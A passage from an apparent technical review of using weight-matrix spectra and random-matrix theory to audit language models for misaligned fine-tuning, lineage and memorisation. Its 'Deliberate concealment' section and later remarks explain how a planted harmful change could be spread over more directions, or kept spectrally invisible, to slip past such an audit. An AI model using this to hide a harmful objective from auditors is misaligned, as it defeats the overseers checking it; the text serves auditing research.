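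*The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, which Aryan Gupta self-published in June 2026, applies this theory to misaligned fine-tuning. The manuscript is purely theoretical. It covers the case where an auditor has the fine-tuned model and its base but no labelled examples of bad behaviour.

Gupta allows the signal to have r directions, with strengths θ₁, …, θᵣ and a total strength τ = θ₁ + … + θᵣ. For a given noise level, fixing τ fixes the sum of the signal's squared entries, which Gupta calls its energy. If the signal is evenly spread, each direction has strength τ/r. It is visible only if τ/r exceeds √γ, which means

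r < τ/√γ

For τ = 4, the limit is 4 in a square 4,096 × 4,096 attention layer and about 6.6 in an 11,008 × 4,096 feed-forward layer. These are typical layer shapes for a language model with 7 billion parameters. The formula for the spike's location shows how the signal fades as it spreads, with the variance of the noise set to 1:

| Rank of the signal | Strength of each direction | Largest eigenvalue, 4,096 × 4,096 (bulk ends at 4.00) | Largest eigenvalue, 11,008 × 4,096 (bulk ends at 2.59) |
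|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.50 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4.08 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00, hidden | 2.74 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 4.00, hidden | 2.60 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 4.00, hidden | 2.59, hidden |

In the square layer, planted changes of rank 1 to 3 are visible, but a rank-4 change is not, because its directions have exactly the threshold strength. In the feed-forward layer, a rank-6 change is visible in theory, but its spike lies only about 0.005 above the bulk. This gap is no larger than the random scatter of the largest eigenvalue in a matrix of this size, so a test would often miss the spike.

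Visibility depends on magnitude as well as rank, so Gupta's summary, "Rank, not magnitude, is the discriminator", is too strong. The limit is proportional to τ, so doubling the strength of the signal doubles the rank at which it disappears. Rank also stops being decisive when the signal is uneven. Suppose a signal in the square layer has 100 directions and τ = 4, but one direction has a strength of 2. That direction produces a spike at 4.5, just as it would in a signal of rank 2. Gupta's proposition covers this case. Detection depends on the strongest direction, and rank matters only because it limits how evenly a given total strength can be spread.

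### What is proved and what is assumed

Gupta's result is that, if the noise model holds, the largest eigenvalue separates misaligned from benign fine-tuning when the misaligned kind puts its signal into fewer than τ/√γ directions and the benign kind spreads the same total signal evenly over at least that many. The mathematics doesn't show that either kind of fine-tuning behaves this way, and Gupta describes that assumption as the bet on which the method depends.

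For the misaligned half, Gupta cites evidence that a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Unrestricted training may still not produce such a concentrated change, because an optimiser that can use thousands of directions may use many of them. Gupta also suggests that narrow forms of misalignment may leave a weaker trace than broad ones.

A study of harmful fine-tuning seems to contradict the assumption. Training on data that weakens a model's safeguards raised the effective rank of its internal activations on harmful prompts, which means the activations became more varied. Gupta replies that this measures the model's response to particular inputs rather than the weight change, and that the study did not match the sizes of the changes. A concentrated change to the weights could well make the activations more varied. The reply resolves the contradiction but does not support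 the assumption.

The test also assumes that everything except the planted change looks like random noise, with a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. Gupta applies it to the weight change ΔW rather than the weights W because trained weight matrices often have heavy tails and do not fit this assumption. The change made by a short fine-tune is more likely to look like noise, but its spectrum can partly reflect the number format used to store the weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that when training kept the weights in a common low-precision format, between 77 and 98 per cent of them never changed, because rounding erased the small updates.

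### The controls

Gupta asks for three main controls. The first is a matched benign model, as described earlier, with the same base, recipe and size of weight change.

Gupta's procedure rescales the two weight changes to the same overall size before comparing them, but this can't undo the effect of longer training. Rescaling multiplies β² and σ² by the same factor, so it changes neither θ nor the result of any test that estimates the noise level from the spectrum. Matching the overall size also does little to match τ, because noise makes up nearly all of the total in Gupta's example. In the square layer with τ = 4, the signal's squared entries sum to about 0.1 per cent of the noise's, so two weight changes could match in size to within 1 per cent and still have very different signals.

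The training itself therefore has to be matched. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this by taking prompts with dangerous answers, generating a benign answer to each, and fine-tuning models on one set of answers or the other with the same recipe. Between 7.4 and 26.4 per cent of responses were misaligned after the dangerous training, compared with at most 0.46 per cent after the benign training. The same pairs of models would suit a spectral test, although the paper measures how far they drifted in a space of traits rather than their weight spectra.

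The second control is to use full fine-tuning instead of an adapter. The developer fixes an adapter's rank in advance, so the rank doesn't show what training would have produced without that limit. An adapter also has no bulk for a spike to stand out from. Gupta's detection argument therefore does not apply to adapters, although they are useful for checking whether a known direction causes a behaviour.

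The third is a permutation null, which replaces the theoretical noise with many copies of the actual weight change, ΔW, each with its entries randomly shuffled. Shuffling keeps every entry's value but destroys the pattern, as in Martin and Mahoney's experiment on MiniAlexNet. The auditor then compares the largest eigenvalue of the original with that of each copy. If the original's is larger than those of all 999 shuffled copies, the p-value is 1/1,000. This test doesn't assume Gaussian entries, and it automatically accounts for the size of the matrix.

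Gupta also allows a version in which the auditor randomly flips the signs of the entries without moving them. The two versions can give different answers when a weight change is pure noise but some columns have much larger entries than others. Shuffling spreads the large entries evenly over the matrix and lowers the largest eigenvalue, so the original appears to contain a signal. Random sign flips keep the large entries in their columns, so the original looks like noise. Language models often have a few coordinates with unusually large values, which Gupta lists among the causes of false spikes, so the sign-flip version seems safer.

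Neither version controls the error rate that matters most to an auditor, which is the share of benign models that the test flags. A 5 per cent false-positive rate means that the test flags 5 per cent of matrices that contain only noise. If benign fine-tuning also leaves a few strong directions, the test will correctly detect that the change is not noise, and an auditor who takes this as a sign of misalignment will be wrong about nearly every such model. Testing many layers adds more false alarms. A language model with 500 million parameters can have 168 weight matrices of the relevant kind, and at a 5 per cent rate the test would flag about eight of them even if every change were noise.

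### Benign fine-tuning also produces spikes

Altaf's experiments provide evidence on the benign half of Gupta's assumption, though they were not designed to test it. Altaf fully fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on ordinary instructions, Wikipedia articles or Python code, and compared the weight changes with random matrices of the same shape. On Qwen, the leading direction of the change from instruction training accounted for an average of 4.2 per cent of the sum of squared entries, compared with 0.6 per cent for noise. In an 896 × 896 layer, a 4.2 per cent share would make the largest eigenvalue about 38 times the average eigenvalue, whereas noise in a square matrix reaches only 4 times the average.

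The same was true of thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. Every weight change had tens to hundreds of directions stronger than the strongest in a random matrix of the same overall size. This comparison is demanding because the overall size includes the signal and so overstates the noise. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) similarly models the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning as structured spikes above a Marchenko–Pastur bulk. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, model ordinary training from random weights and find that it also pushes eigenvalues out of the bulk through a Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

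If these models are typical, benign fine-tuning also crosses the threshold, so it is not diffuse in the sense that Gupta's argument requires. Gupta accepts that in that case the threshold does not separate benign from misaligned fine-tuning. A weaker version of the argument might still hold if both kinds of fine-tuning produce spikes but misaligned fine-tuning produces larger ones. Altaf's experiments cannot rule this out because they include no misaligned model.

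Altaf's results suggest that the comparison would be difficult, because harmless differences in training data also have large effects. The stable rank falls as the leading direction becomes more dominant. On Qwen, it ranged from 4.2 per cent of its maximum after training on Wikipedia text with the word order scrambled to 11.4 per cent after a longer run on code. Noise gave 43.6 per cent. Altaf doesn't know why the scrambled text, which has almost nothing to learn beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated change. Gupta's test would take that change as the strongest sign of a planted objective among these runs.

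What a model learns can also have almost no effect on concentration. Altaf trained Qwen with direct preference optimisation on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model chose the preferred answer in 65 per cent of held-out pairs, and the second in 51 per cent, which is close to chance. Their stable ranks were 5.3 and 5.5 per cent of the maximum. Altaf tested only one model, and the preference signal was modest, so stronger preference training might have a clearer effect.

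A spike by itself therefore shows only that a weight change is concentrated, which reveals little about how the change affects the model. In a further test by Altaf, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B solved 59.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, and the released assistant, which is the base plus its real weight change, solved 64.5 per cent. When Altaf instead gave the base a change with the same singular values in every layer but random directions, it solved only 5.8 per cent.

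Gupta proposes to close part of this gap with the leading eigenvector, which estimates the signal's direction when the signal is above the threshold. An auditor could push the model's activations in both directions along that eigenvector and check whether the misaligned behaviour grows and shrinks. A positive result would be much better evidence than the spike, but it would come from an experiment on the model's behaviour rather than from weight statistics alone. The auditor would also need some idea of which behaviour to look for, so the method would no longer be entirely label-free.

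### Deliberate concealment

Everything so far assumes nobody is trying to defeat the test. Gupta does not claim the test is robust against a developer who knows about it and spreads a harmful change over more directions. In the square layer with τ = 4, splitting the change equally over four directions would be enough to hide the signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours can be computationally infeasible to detect with any statistic, even given full access to the weights.

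## What the spectra of public language models track

Random-matrix theory predicts when a planted change would show up in a spectrum, but it cannot predict which properties of real models affect their spectra. Released models provide some evidence, because anyone can download their weights and compare them with what the developers have published about accuracy, ancestry and training. This evidence is observational, and models that differ in one respect usually differ in several others, so a correlation with one property may be due to another.

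### Accuracy in image models

Accuracy was the first property researchers compared with spectra on a large scale. In the VGG family of image classifiers, Martin and Mahoney's score (α weighted by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue) fell almost linearly as accuracy rose, from 1.84 for the least accurate model (68.97 per cent) to 0.81 for the most accurate (74.27 per cent). Most other families showed the same trend with more scatter, but three contradicted it. In one of the three, FDMobileNet, the score rose from 6.40 to 7.10 as accuracy rose from 44 to 65 per cent.

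Even where the trend held, the score may have been tracking size, because in most families the more accurate models were also deeper or wider. The average logarithm of the weight norm, which ignores the shape of the spectrum, did nearly as well. Some ResNet models had negative scores because their largest eigenvalues were below 1 and had negative logarithms. In such a layer, a larger α lowers the score, reversing the theory's rule that a smaller α is better. Later experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, described earlier, added to the doubts.

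### A signature made of layer exponents

In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) kept the exponents of all the layers instead of averaging them. A standard transformer language model is a stack of blocks, each with seven large weight matrices. The query, key, value and output matrices belong to attention, the step that moves information between positions in the text. The other three belong to the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Llama-2-7b, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 blocks, so its signature has 224 exponents, one per matrix, for nearly 7 billion weights.

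Zhang and colleagues compute each exponent with the Hill estimator, which uses the formula for α given earlier. They always apply it to the largest half of the eigenvalues rather than searching for the start of the tail. This makes the estimate fast and stable, but it also means the exponent describes the shape of the upper half of the spectrum whether or not that half follows a power law.

To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues take one type of matrix at a time and compute the rank correlation between the two models' exponents across blocks. Suppose the query matrices in four successive blocks have exponents of 2.1, 2.6, 3.0 and 2.4 in one model and 2.3, 2.9, 3.4 and 2.5 in another. The values differ, but the blocks rank in the same order, so the correlation is 1. The similarity of the two models is the average of this correlation over the seven matrix types.

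This similarity identifies a model's ancestry very accurately. Zhang and colleagues assigned each of 128 fine-tuned models to the most similar of eight base models and got 126 right. The hard cases were mainly two versions of the same base, Mistral-7B. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b scored 0.97 to 0.99 against it, while six separately trained models scored 0.60 to 0.92. Three models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.99 against their starting points.

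The comparison with the models' outputs matters more for detecting misalignment. Zhang and colleagues also ran an existing method that scores how similar two models' outputs are on 300 questions.

| Model compared with Llama-2-7b | Similarity of signatures | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5, a chat assistant fine-tuned from it | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7b, fine-tuned from it | 0.97 | 0.56 |
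| Chinese-Llama-2-7b, fine-tuned from it | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2-7b with 70 per cent of its weights removed | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Llama-7b, its separately trained predecessor | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Further training in Chinese changed the outputs almost completely but hardly changed the signature. Removing most of the weights had the opposite effect. The output score is crude, as its value of 0.99 for a separately trained model shows, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, a signature that barely changes when a model switches language seems unlikely to change when the model adopts a different goal in the same language.

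The signature is stable partly because it is insensitive to changes in the weights. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to every weight, with the same standard deviation as the weights themselves, the similarity remained about 0.98. The exponents rose, but their order across the blocks hardly changed. Rotating a matrix's inputs and outputs also leaves the signature exactly unchanged. This helps in recognising a disguised copy, but it also means that an exponent doesn't reveal what the matrix computes, as explained earlier.

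The pattern of exponents across the layers forms early in training. In the pre-training run that Zhang and colleagues followed, the exponents began high and nearly uniform, as expected of random matrices. The pattern changed a great deal in the first 16,000 steps and little after that, although the weights continued to change.

CodeLlama shows that later training can change a model's signature. It is Llama-2 after extensive further training on code, and its descendants form a separate cluster within the Llama-2 family. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training (any training after the general pre-training on text) alters signatures in a structured way. But CodeLlama's further training was much longer than ordinary fine-tuning and also differed in content, so the cluster could reflect the amount of training, what the model learned from it, or both.

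### Benchmark scores of language models

Signatures also predict benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues took 499 models with between 19 million and 70 billion parameters and repeatedly split them at random into two halves. They predicted the scores of each model in one half from the scores of the three models in the other half with the most similar signatures. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the models scored between 23 and 71 per cent, the average error was 1.95 points, compared with 3.14 for a method based on the models' internal activations.

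However, a random split puts close relatives in both halves, so a method that recognises a model's family can predict its score from its relatives' scores without detecting anything about quality. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the method within two families, using fine-tuned models that had gained more than 5 points over their base. The agreement between predicted and true rankings was statistically significant in seven of eight tests, all except MMLU in the Llama-2-13b family. Shared base models therefore do not fully explain the method's predictions, although the models in a family may form smaller groups with a shared recipe. The average score of each model's known relatives would be a useful baseline, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

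The benchmark closest to an alignment property is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The signature's average error there was 2.99 points, against 1.96 for the activation method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that activations better capture specific capabilities, while weight spectra reflect the broader capacity acquired in pre-training. A goal is arguably more like a specific capability than a broad capacity. In any case, a low TruthfulQA score can come from ignorance or imitation as easily as from an intention to deceive.

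### Tracing ancestry through attention

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method, GhostSpec, to catch developers who present a modified public model as their own. A developer can make a simple disguise by multiplying a query matrix by 10 and dividing the matching key matrix by 10. This changes the singular values of both matrices but not the model's behavior, because in basic attention only the product of the two matrices affects the output. GhostSpec therefore uses the singular values of the product. It does the same for the value and output matrices, and it can align models with different numbers of layers. Using the products partly solves the earlier problem that one function can have many spectra, but only for the attention matrices.

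In a preliminary test on the ordinary attention matrices, the average squared difference between normalised spectra was 0.0002 for Llama-2-7b and its fine-tuned versions and 0.0183 for unrelated models. On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means that a method finds every related pair and raises no false alarms. That score is somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the same 55 pairs. When Zhang and colleagues compared GhostSpec with their own method, GhostSpec gave similarities of 0.89 to 0.94 for three models unrelated to Llama-2-7b, but only 0.46 for one reinforcement-learning model and its base model.

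Both methods have been applied to a public dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derives from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models had a similarity of 0.93 under GhostSpec and 0.91 under the signature method, while Pangu's similarity to Llama-2-13b was close to zero under both. Wang and colleagues say more evidence is needed to confirm the lineage.

Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by fine-tuning a small Llama model with an extra reward for moving its spectrum away from the original. They found it hard to move the spectrum far without harming performance. This is reassuring about detecting plagiarists, who need the spectrum to change, but not about detecting misalignment. Someone hiding a harmful objective would prefer the spectrum to stay the same, and ordinary fine-tuning already leaves it nearly unchanged.

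Ancestry can still help with a safety audit. An auditor needs to know which base model a developer started from to compute the weight change ΔW, and these methods can identify the most likely candidate.

### What post-training does to the singular values

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) examines why fine-tuned models keep the spectra of their base models. It compares four base models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, with their instruct versions, which are trained to follow instructions, and their reasoning versions, which are trained to write out long chains of thought by imitating a larger model.

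For each matrix, He and Cao divided every singular value after post-training by the corresponding one before it. The ratios were almost constant across the largest 90 per cent of singular values. In the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they averaged between 0.90 and 0.91 for every type of matrix, with standard deviations of at most 0.005. In the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were between 0.995 and 0.998. By comparison, the ratios between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a general-purpose Qwen model of the same architecture averaged 0.63 to 0.73, with standard deviations of up to 0.17.

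Uniformly scaling a weight matrix affects the model but leaves α and the stable rank unchanged. For example, multiplying both the query and key matrices by 0.9 multiplies the attention scores by 0.81, so the model spreads its attention more evenly. He and Cao compare this to changing a temperature setting.

In all four reasoning models, the singular values of the attention output matrices grew by a factor of 1.36 to 1.41, while the other matrices stayed within about 5 per cent of their original scale. A statistic based on the norm of the attention output matrices could therefore pick out these models, but statistics of the spectrum's shape would miss the increase because it was nearly uniform. All four models came from the same DeepSeek series, so the increase may be due to DeepSeek's training recipe rather than to reasoning in general.

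The singular vectors changed more. He and Cao found that the rotation of the input directions closely matched the rotation of the output directions, and they summarise post-training as

W_post ≈ (U_base Q)(cΣ_base)(V_base Q)ᵀ,

where c is the scaling factor and Q is an orthogonal matrix shared by both sides. They saw the same pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning and in Gemma-2-2B-it, which Google trained on human preferences to make it more helpful and safer.

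### Swapping the spectrum and the directions

He and Cao tested this description by altering the models and measuring how well they still worked. In one experiment, they kept a post-trained model's singular vectors but replaced its singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a rounded scaling factor. As a control, they used singular values from the general-purpose Qwen model instead. In another experiment, they restored the base model's singular vectors on one side of each attention matrix, then tried to repair the damage by applying the rotation measured on the other side. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

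| Version of the model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.1 | 65.5 | 48.0 | 30.4 |
| Base singular values, times 0.9 | 85.6 | 61.7 | 49.5 | 26.0 |
| Singular values from the general-purpose model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base singular vectors on one side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| That side repaired with the other side's rotation | 84.5 | 66.2 | 41.3 | 27.7 |

The first swap is the most informative for weight statistics. A model with the base model's spectrum and the post-trained model's directions performed much like the post-trained model, though it scored somewhat lower on MATH-500 and GPQA. Larger instruct models gave similar results. Some reasoning models improved. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 62.7 to 72.3 per cent on GSM8K, while its average answer shrank from 729 to 451 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). He and Cao cut answers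 off at 1,024 tokens, so shorter answers may account for part of the gain.

The two failures are harder to interpret. The general-purpose model's singular values are about 30 per cent smaller as well as differently distributed, so the control changed both the scale and the shape of the spectrum. The version with base vectors on one side produced nonsense instead of reverting to the base model's behaviour. This shows that a network depends on the right inputs being connected to the right outputs. Breaking those connections would ruin any model, so the result does not show that the rotation contains what post-training taught.

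The shared rotation may also be less distinctive than it looks, since almost any small change to a matrix can produce one. Suppose a matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 9.9) changes to one with rows (10, 0.02) and (0.01, 9.9). The singular values move only from 10 and 9.9 to 10.002 and 9.898, but the input and output directions both turn by a little over 8 degrees, within 0.03 degrees of each other. When two singular values are nearly equal, their directions are poorly determined, so a slight change to the matrix can turn them a long way, and it turns the input and output directions together. Large weight matrices have many nearly equal singular values. He and Cao compared post-training with a separately pre-trained model, whose weights differ much more, but random noise the same size as the real weight change would be a better control.

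If this explanation is right, the coordinated rotation mainly shows that post-training changes the weights only slightly. Harmful fine-tuning would then produce the rotation as readily as benign fine-tuning.

### Looking for a small shift in the full weights

These studies show that a whole round of post-training, including the kind meant to make a model helpful and safe, can leave the shape of the spectrum almost unchanged. A change of goals would have to affect the spectrum more than that to stand out. The results don't prove that misalignment leaves the spectrum unchanged, because none of the studies included a deliberately misaligned model, and He and Cao measured mathematics and knowledge, not refusals or honesty.

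A small effect is easily lost in the differences between base models, and this difficulty is worst for an auditor who has only one model. As an invented example, suppose that an exponent varies between base models with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that misaligned fine-tuning raises it by 0.01. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is 0.51, barely better than guessing. If the auditor instead knows each model's base and can measure the shift directly, and benign fine-tuning produces shifts with a standard deviation of 0.01, the AUROC rises to 0.76.

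### Small singular values

These measurements leave out the low end of the spectrum, where fine-tuning may matter most. The Hill estimator uses only the upper half of the eigenvalues, and He and Cao's table of ratios omits the lowest tenth of the singular values, where they saw fluctuations they considered negligible. According to Wang and colleagues, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow found in *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) that fine-tuning mainly affects directions with small singular values. Removing those directions did much more damage after fine-tuning than before it.

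A small singular value can have a large effect if typical inputs have a large component along its direction. A singular value of 0.1 acting on an input component of 50 contributes 5 to the output, as much as a singular value of 10 acting on a component of 0.5. A statistic dominated by the largest singular values would miss the first contribution.

This seems to conflict with He and Cao's swap, which replaced all the singular values, including the smallest, with little loss. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning changes the directions attached to the small singular values more than the values themselves. The swap keeps those directions, whereas removing a singular value also removes the link between its input and output directions. If this explanation is right, an auditor who included the smallest singular values in a spectral statistic would still miss most of what fine-tuning had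 changed.

### Whether subtracting the base solves the problem

As shown earlier, ΔW reveals rotations that leave the singular values unchanged, so an auditor who can identify the base model is much better off with ΔW than with the full weights.

But subtracting the base weights can mislead when post-training rescales a matrix. If every weight shrinks by 10 per cent and nothing else changes, then ΔW = −0.1W, and its spectrum is the base model's spectrum at a tenth of the size, including any spikes and heavy tail. A base direction with a singular value of 50 appears in ΔW with a singular value of 5. If fine-tuning also added a new direction of strength 3, the leading singular vector would still point to the old one. This is a realistic concern, because the shrinkage was close to 10 per cent in the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. An auditor can reduce the problem by subtracting the multiple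 of W that best fits the fine-tuned matrix, instead of W itself.

Even after this correction, the auditor still needs matched benign models to know what is normal, because benign fine-tuning also produces strong leading directions.

### Heavy tails from noisy training

Even the most modest use of a spectrum, showing that a network has learned something, requires an inference. Hodgkinson and Mahoney proved in *Multiplicative Noise and Heavy Tails in Stochastic Optimization* (2021) that the randomness of training can itself produce heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues cite this result as theoretical support for heavy-tailed self-regularisation, but it also offers an explanation for the tails other than learning.

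The mechanism is visible with a single weight w that predicts a target y from an input x. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is η, one training step replaces w with

(1 − ηx²)w + ηxy

The first term multiplies the existing weight by a factor that depends on the randomly chosen example, and the second adds noise. The factor usually shrinks the weight, but when ηx² is greater than 2 it increases the weight's magnitude. A run of such examples can make the weight very large.

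To see why this gives a power law, suppose each step doubles the size of the weight with probability 1/5 and halves it with probability 4/5, while a little added noise keeps it from shrinking to zero. The chance that the weight ever grows to twice its current size is 1/4, the chance that it reaches four times its current size is 1/16, and so on. Over a long run, the chance of finding the weight above a threshold therefore falls to about a quarter of what it was each time the threshold doubles, which is a power law. The argument doesn't require y to be related to x, so the tail can appear even when the data contain nothing to learn.

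Multiplicative noise also predicts lighter tails for larger batches, the trend seen in MiniAlexNet. Averaging x² over a large batch makes the factor vary less, so its absolute value rarely exceeds 1. Martin and Mahoney attributed the trend to finer correlations in the data, and both explanations may be partly right.

Hodgkinson and Mahoney's theorem does not directly explain the spectra, because it concerns the size of the parameters, whereas the shuffling test on MiniAlexNet traced the heavy tail to correlations among the weights. Noise could still be the cause. The gradient from a single example changes a weight matrix along one input direction and one output direction, so random growth could build up along whole directions, and shuffling would destroy that pattern too. To tell whether the correlations come from noise or from what the data contain, researchers need to vary the content of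 the data while keeping the batch size and step size fixed, which they cannot do with models that others have already trained.

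## Training experiments on memorisation, noise and generalisation

Researchers can run such controlled experiments on small networks because they can train the same network repeatedly and change only the data or the length of training. These experiments are the best evidence that a spectrum can show what kind of learning took place, as well as how much.

### Random labels

One way to change what a network learns is to shuffle the labels of its training images. A large enough network can still fit them, but the labels no longer follow a rule, so it has to memorise the images one by one. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on real and on shuffled labels until it got over 99 per cent of the training set right. On new digits it scored 98.3 per cent after real labels and 9.9 per cent, about chance, after shuffled ones. The spectra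 of the first layer also differed:

| First layer, 512 eigenvalues | Before training | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above the initial random edge | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail exponent α | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Effective rank, as a share of its maximum | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Gap from the best-fitting Marchenko–Pastur curve | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Loftus proposes that a rule for sorting images into k classes needs about k directions in the weights, whereas unrelated labels need one direction each, up to the number the layer has. The counts roughly fit this explanation, with 33 eigenvalues above the edge for real labels and 389 for shuffled ones. But Loftus computed the edge from the initial weights, so overall growth in the weights would also push eigenvalues past it. The effective rank, which measures how many directions a matrix uses regardless of its overall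 size, was lower for shuffled labels, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

Other networks more clearly show higher rank after training on random labels. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the effective rank of the first fully connected layer was 0.69 after training on real labels and 0.93 after training on shuffled ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that inner layers have low rank when trained on true labels and much higher rank when trained on random ones. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) varies the amount of data instead, and associates learned features with one dominant singular value and memorisation with a more even spread of singular values.

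Loftus then trained the digit classifier at 21 levels of label noise, from no random labels to all random. The α of a middle layer predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.984, where 1 is perfect, while the best measure based on weight norms reached 0.149. The training settings were the same throughout, so the data must have changed the tail. This doesn't quite rule out training noise as the cause, because random labels keep the network's errors, and therefore its gradients, large for longer.

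The prediction failed when Loftus kept the labels clean and varied the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) across 180 configurations. The R² for α fell to 0.167, slightly below the total weight norm's 0.219. An auditor could therefore use α to estimate label noise only after calibrating it on networks trained the same way.

### Harder data and heavier tails

Loftus found lighter tails with worse data, but earlier experiments by Meng and Yao (2021), in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, seem to show heavier ones. Their synthetic data had up to eight classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. When the centres were far apart, the trained layers had a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with roughly one spike per class. When Meng and Yao moved the centres together until the classes overlapped, the bulk developed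 a heavy tail. The contrast was similar on real images. With a batch size of 16, three networks reached 99 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, with spectra close to the Marchenko–Pastur curve, and 64 to 81 per cent on CIFAR-10, with heavy tails.

Part of the conflict is over the meaning of "heavy-tailed". Meng and Yao use the term for a spectrum whose bulk visibly departs from the random curve, and they do not fit an exponent. By that standard, Loftus's digit network also departed further after training on shuffled labels (0.23 against 0.07), although its fitted tail was lighter. This difference in definition does not explain the result for the convolutional network. After it memorised shuffled labels, its first fully connected layer still looked nearly random, with an α of 6.1 against 2.1 for real labels. Loftus suggests that this network stored the memorised images in its convolutional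 layers, so which layers show signs of memorisation may depend on the architecture.

Meng and Yao accept that a heavy tail can mean either that a network has overfitted poor data or that it has successfully extracted complex features. They tried using the spectrum's departure from the random curve as a signal to stop training. On very noisy synthetic data, the signal came in epoch 7 (the seventh pass through the data), when test accuracy was 25.8 per cent, and further training lowered it to 20.2 per cent. But when they trained LeNet on CIFAR-10, the signal came in epoch 8, when accuracy was 61.6 per cent, and further training raised it to 65.0 per cent.

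### Where a network keeps its exceptions

*Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* locates memorised labels by setting singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, until training accuracy falls. In one convolutional layer of a small AlexNet trained on clean labels, about 90 per cent of the singular values could be removed before accuracy dropped sharply. With fully shuffled labels, the limit was about 30 per cent. This is the evidence for the finding mentioned earlier that wrong labels are stored mainly in the middle of the spectrum. The singular vectors there still passed a statistical test for randomness, so a network can store memorised labels in a part of the spectrum that looks like noise.

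Removing the smaller singular values and shrinking the largest ones raised test accuracy by up to 6 per cent in fully connected networks trained on partly shuffled labels. This did not work in networks trained far past perfect training accuracy, apparently because the rule and the exceptions had become mixed.

The neat separation may not hold for language models either, since their smallest singular values also matter. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) found that in the language model Pythia, the directions attached to these values came to match the model's internal activity only late in training.

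Some traces of memorisation may also disappear before an auditor sees the weights. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that gradients spread over more directions while a network memorises wrong labels, then return to fewer once it has fitted them.

### Grokking and its reversal

The other experiments keep the data fixed and extend the training. In grokking, a network fits its training set early but does badly on new examples for a long time, then abruptly improves. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks far beyond that point. Accuracy on new examples then fell while training accuracy stayed almost perfect, a phase they call anti-grokking.

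Training and test accuracy alone cannot distinguish the phase before grokking from the one after it, since the network fits the training set and fails on new examples in both. Prakash and Martin distinguish them with a test for "correlation traps":

1. Take a layer's weight matrix from a saved copy of the network.
2. Shuffle its entries at random.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix.
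4. Fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve to them.
5. Count the eigenvalues that lie beyond the curve's upper edge by more than the random scatter expected there. Each is a trap.

Shuffling usually returns a trained layer to the random curve, as it did in Martin and Mahoney's MiniAlexNet. A spike can survive only if the entries' values are unusual. For a 4,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, the earlier threshold formula implies that a trap appears if the average entry differs from zero by more than about 0.022, or if a single entry is larger than about 45. In an earlier version of the work, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), Prakash and Martin attributed traps to a shift in the average. They now say the usual cause is a small group of large entries.

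They ran the test on three tasks. The first network classified digits after training on 1,000 images for up to 10 million steps. The second was a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The third was an eight-layer model of the GPT-2 type that learned invented facts and had to combine two of them to answer a new question. Prakash and Martin give these figures for the first two:

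| | Before grokking | After grokking | Anti-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Digits: traps in second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition: accuracy on new sums | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition: average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

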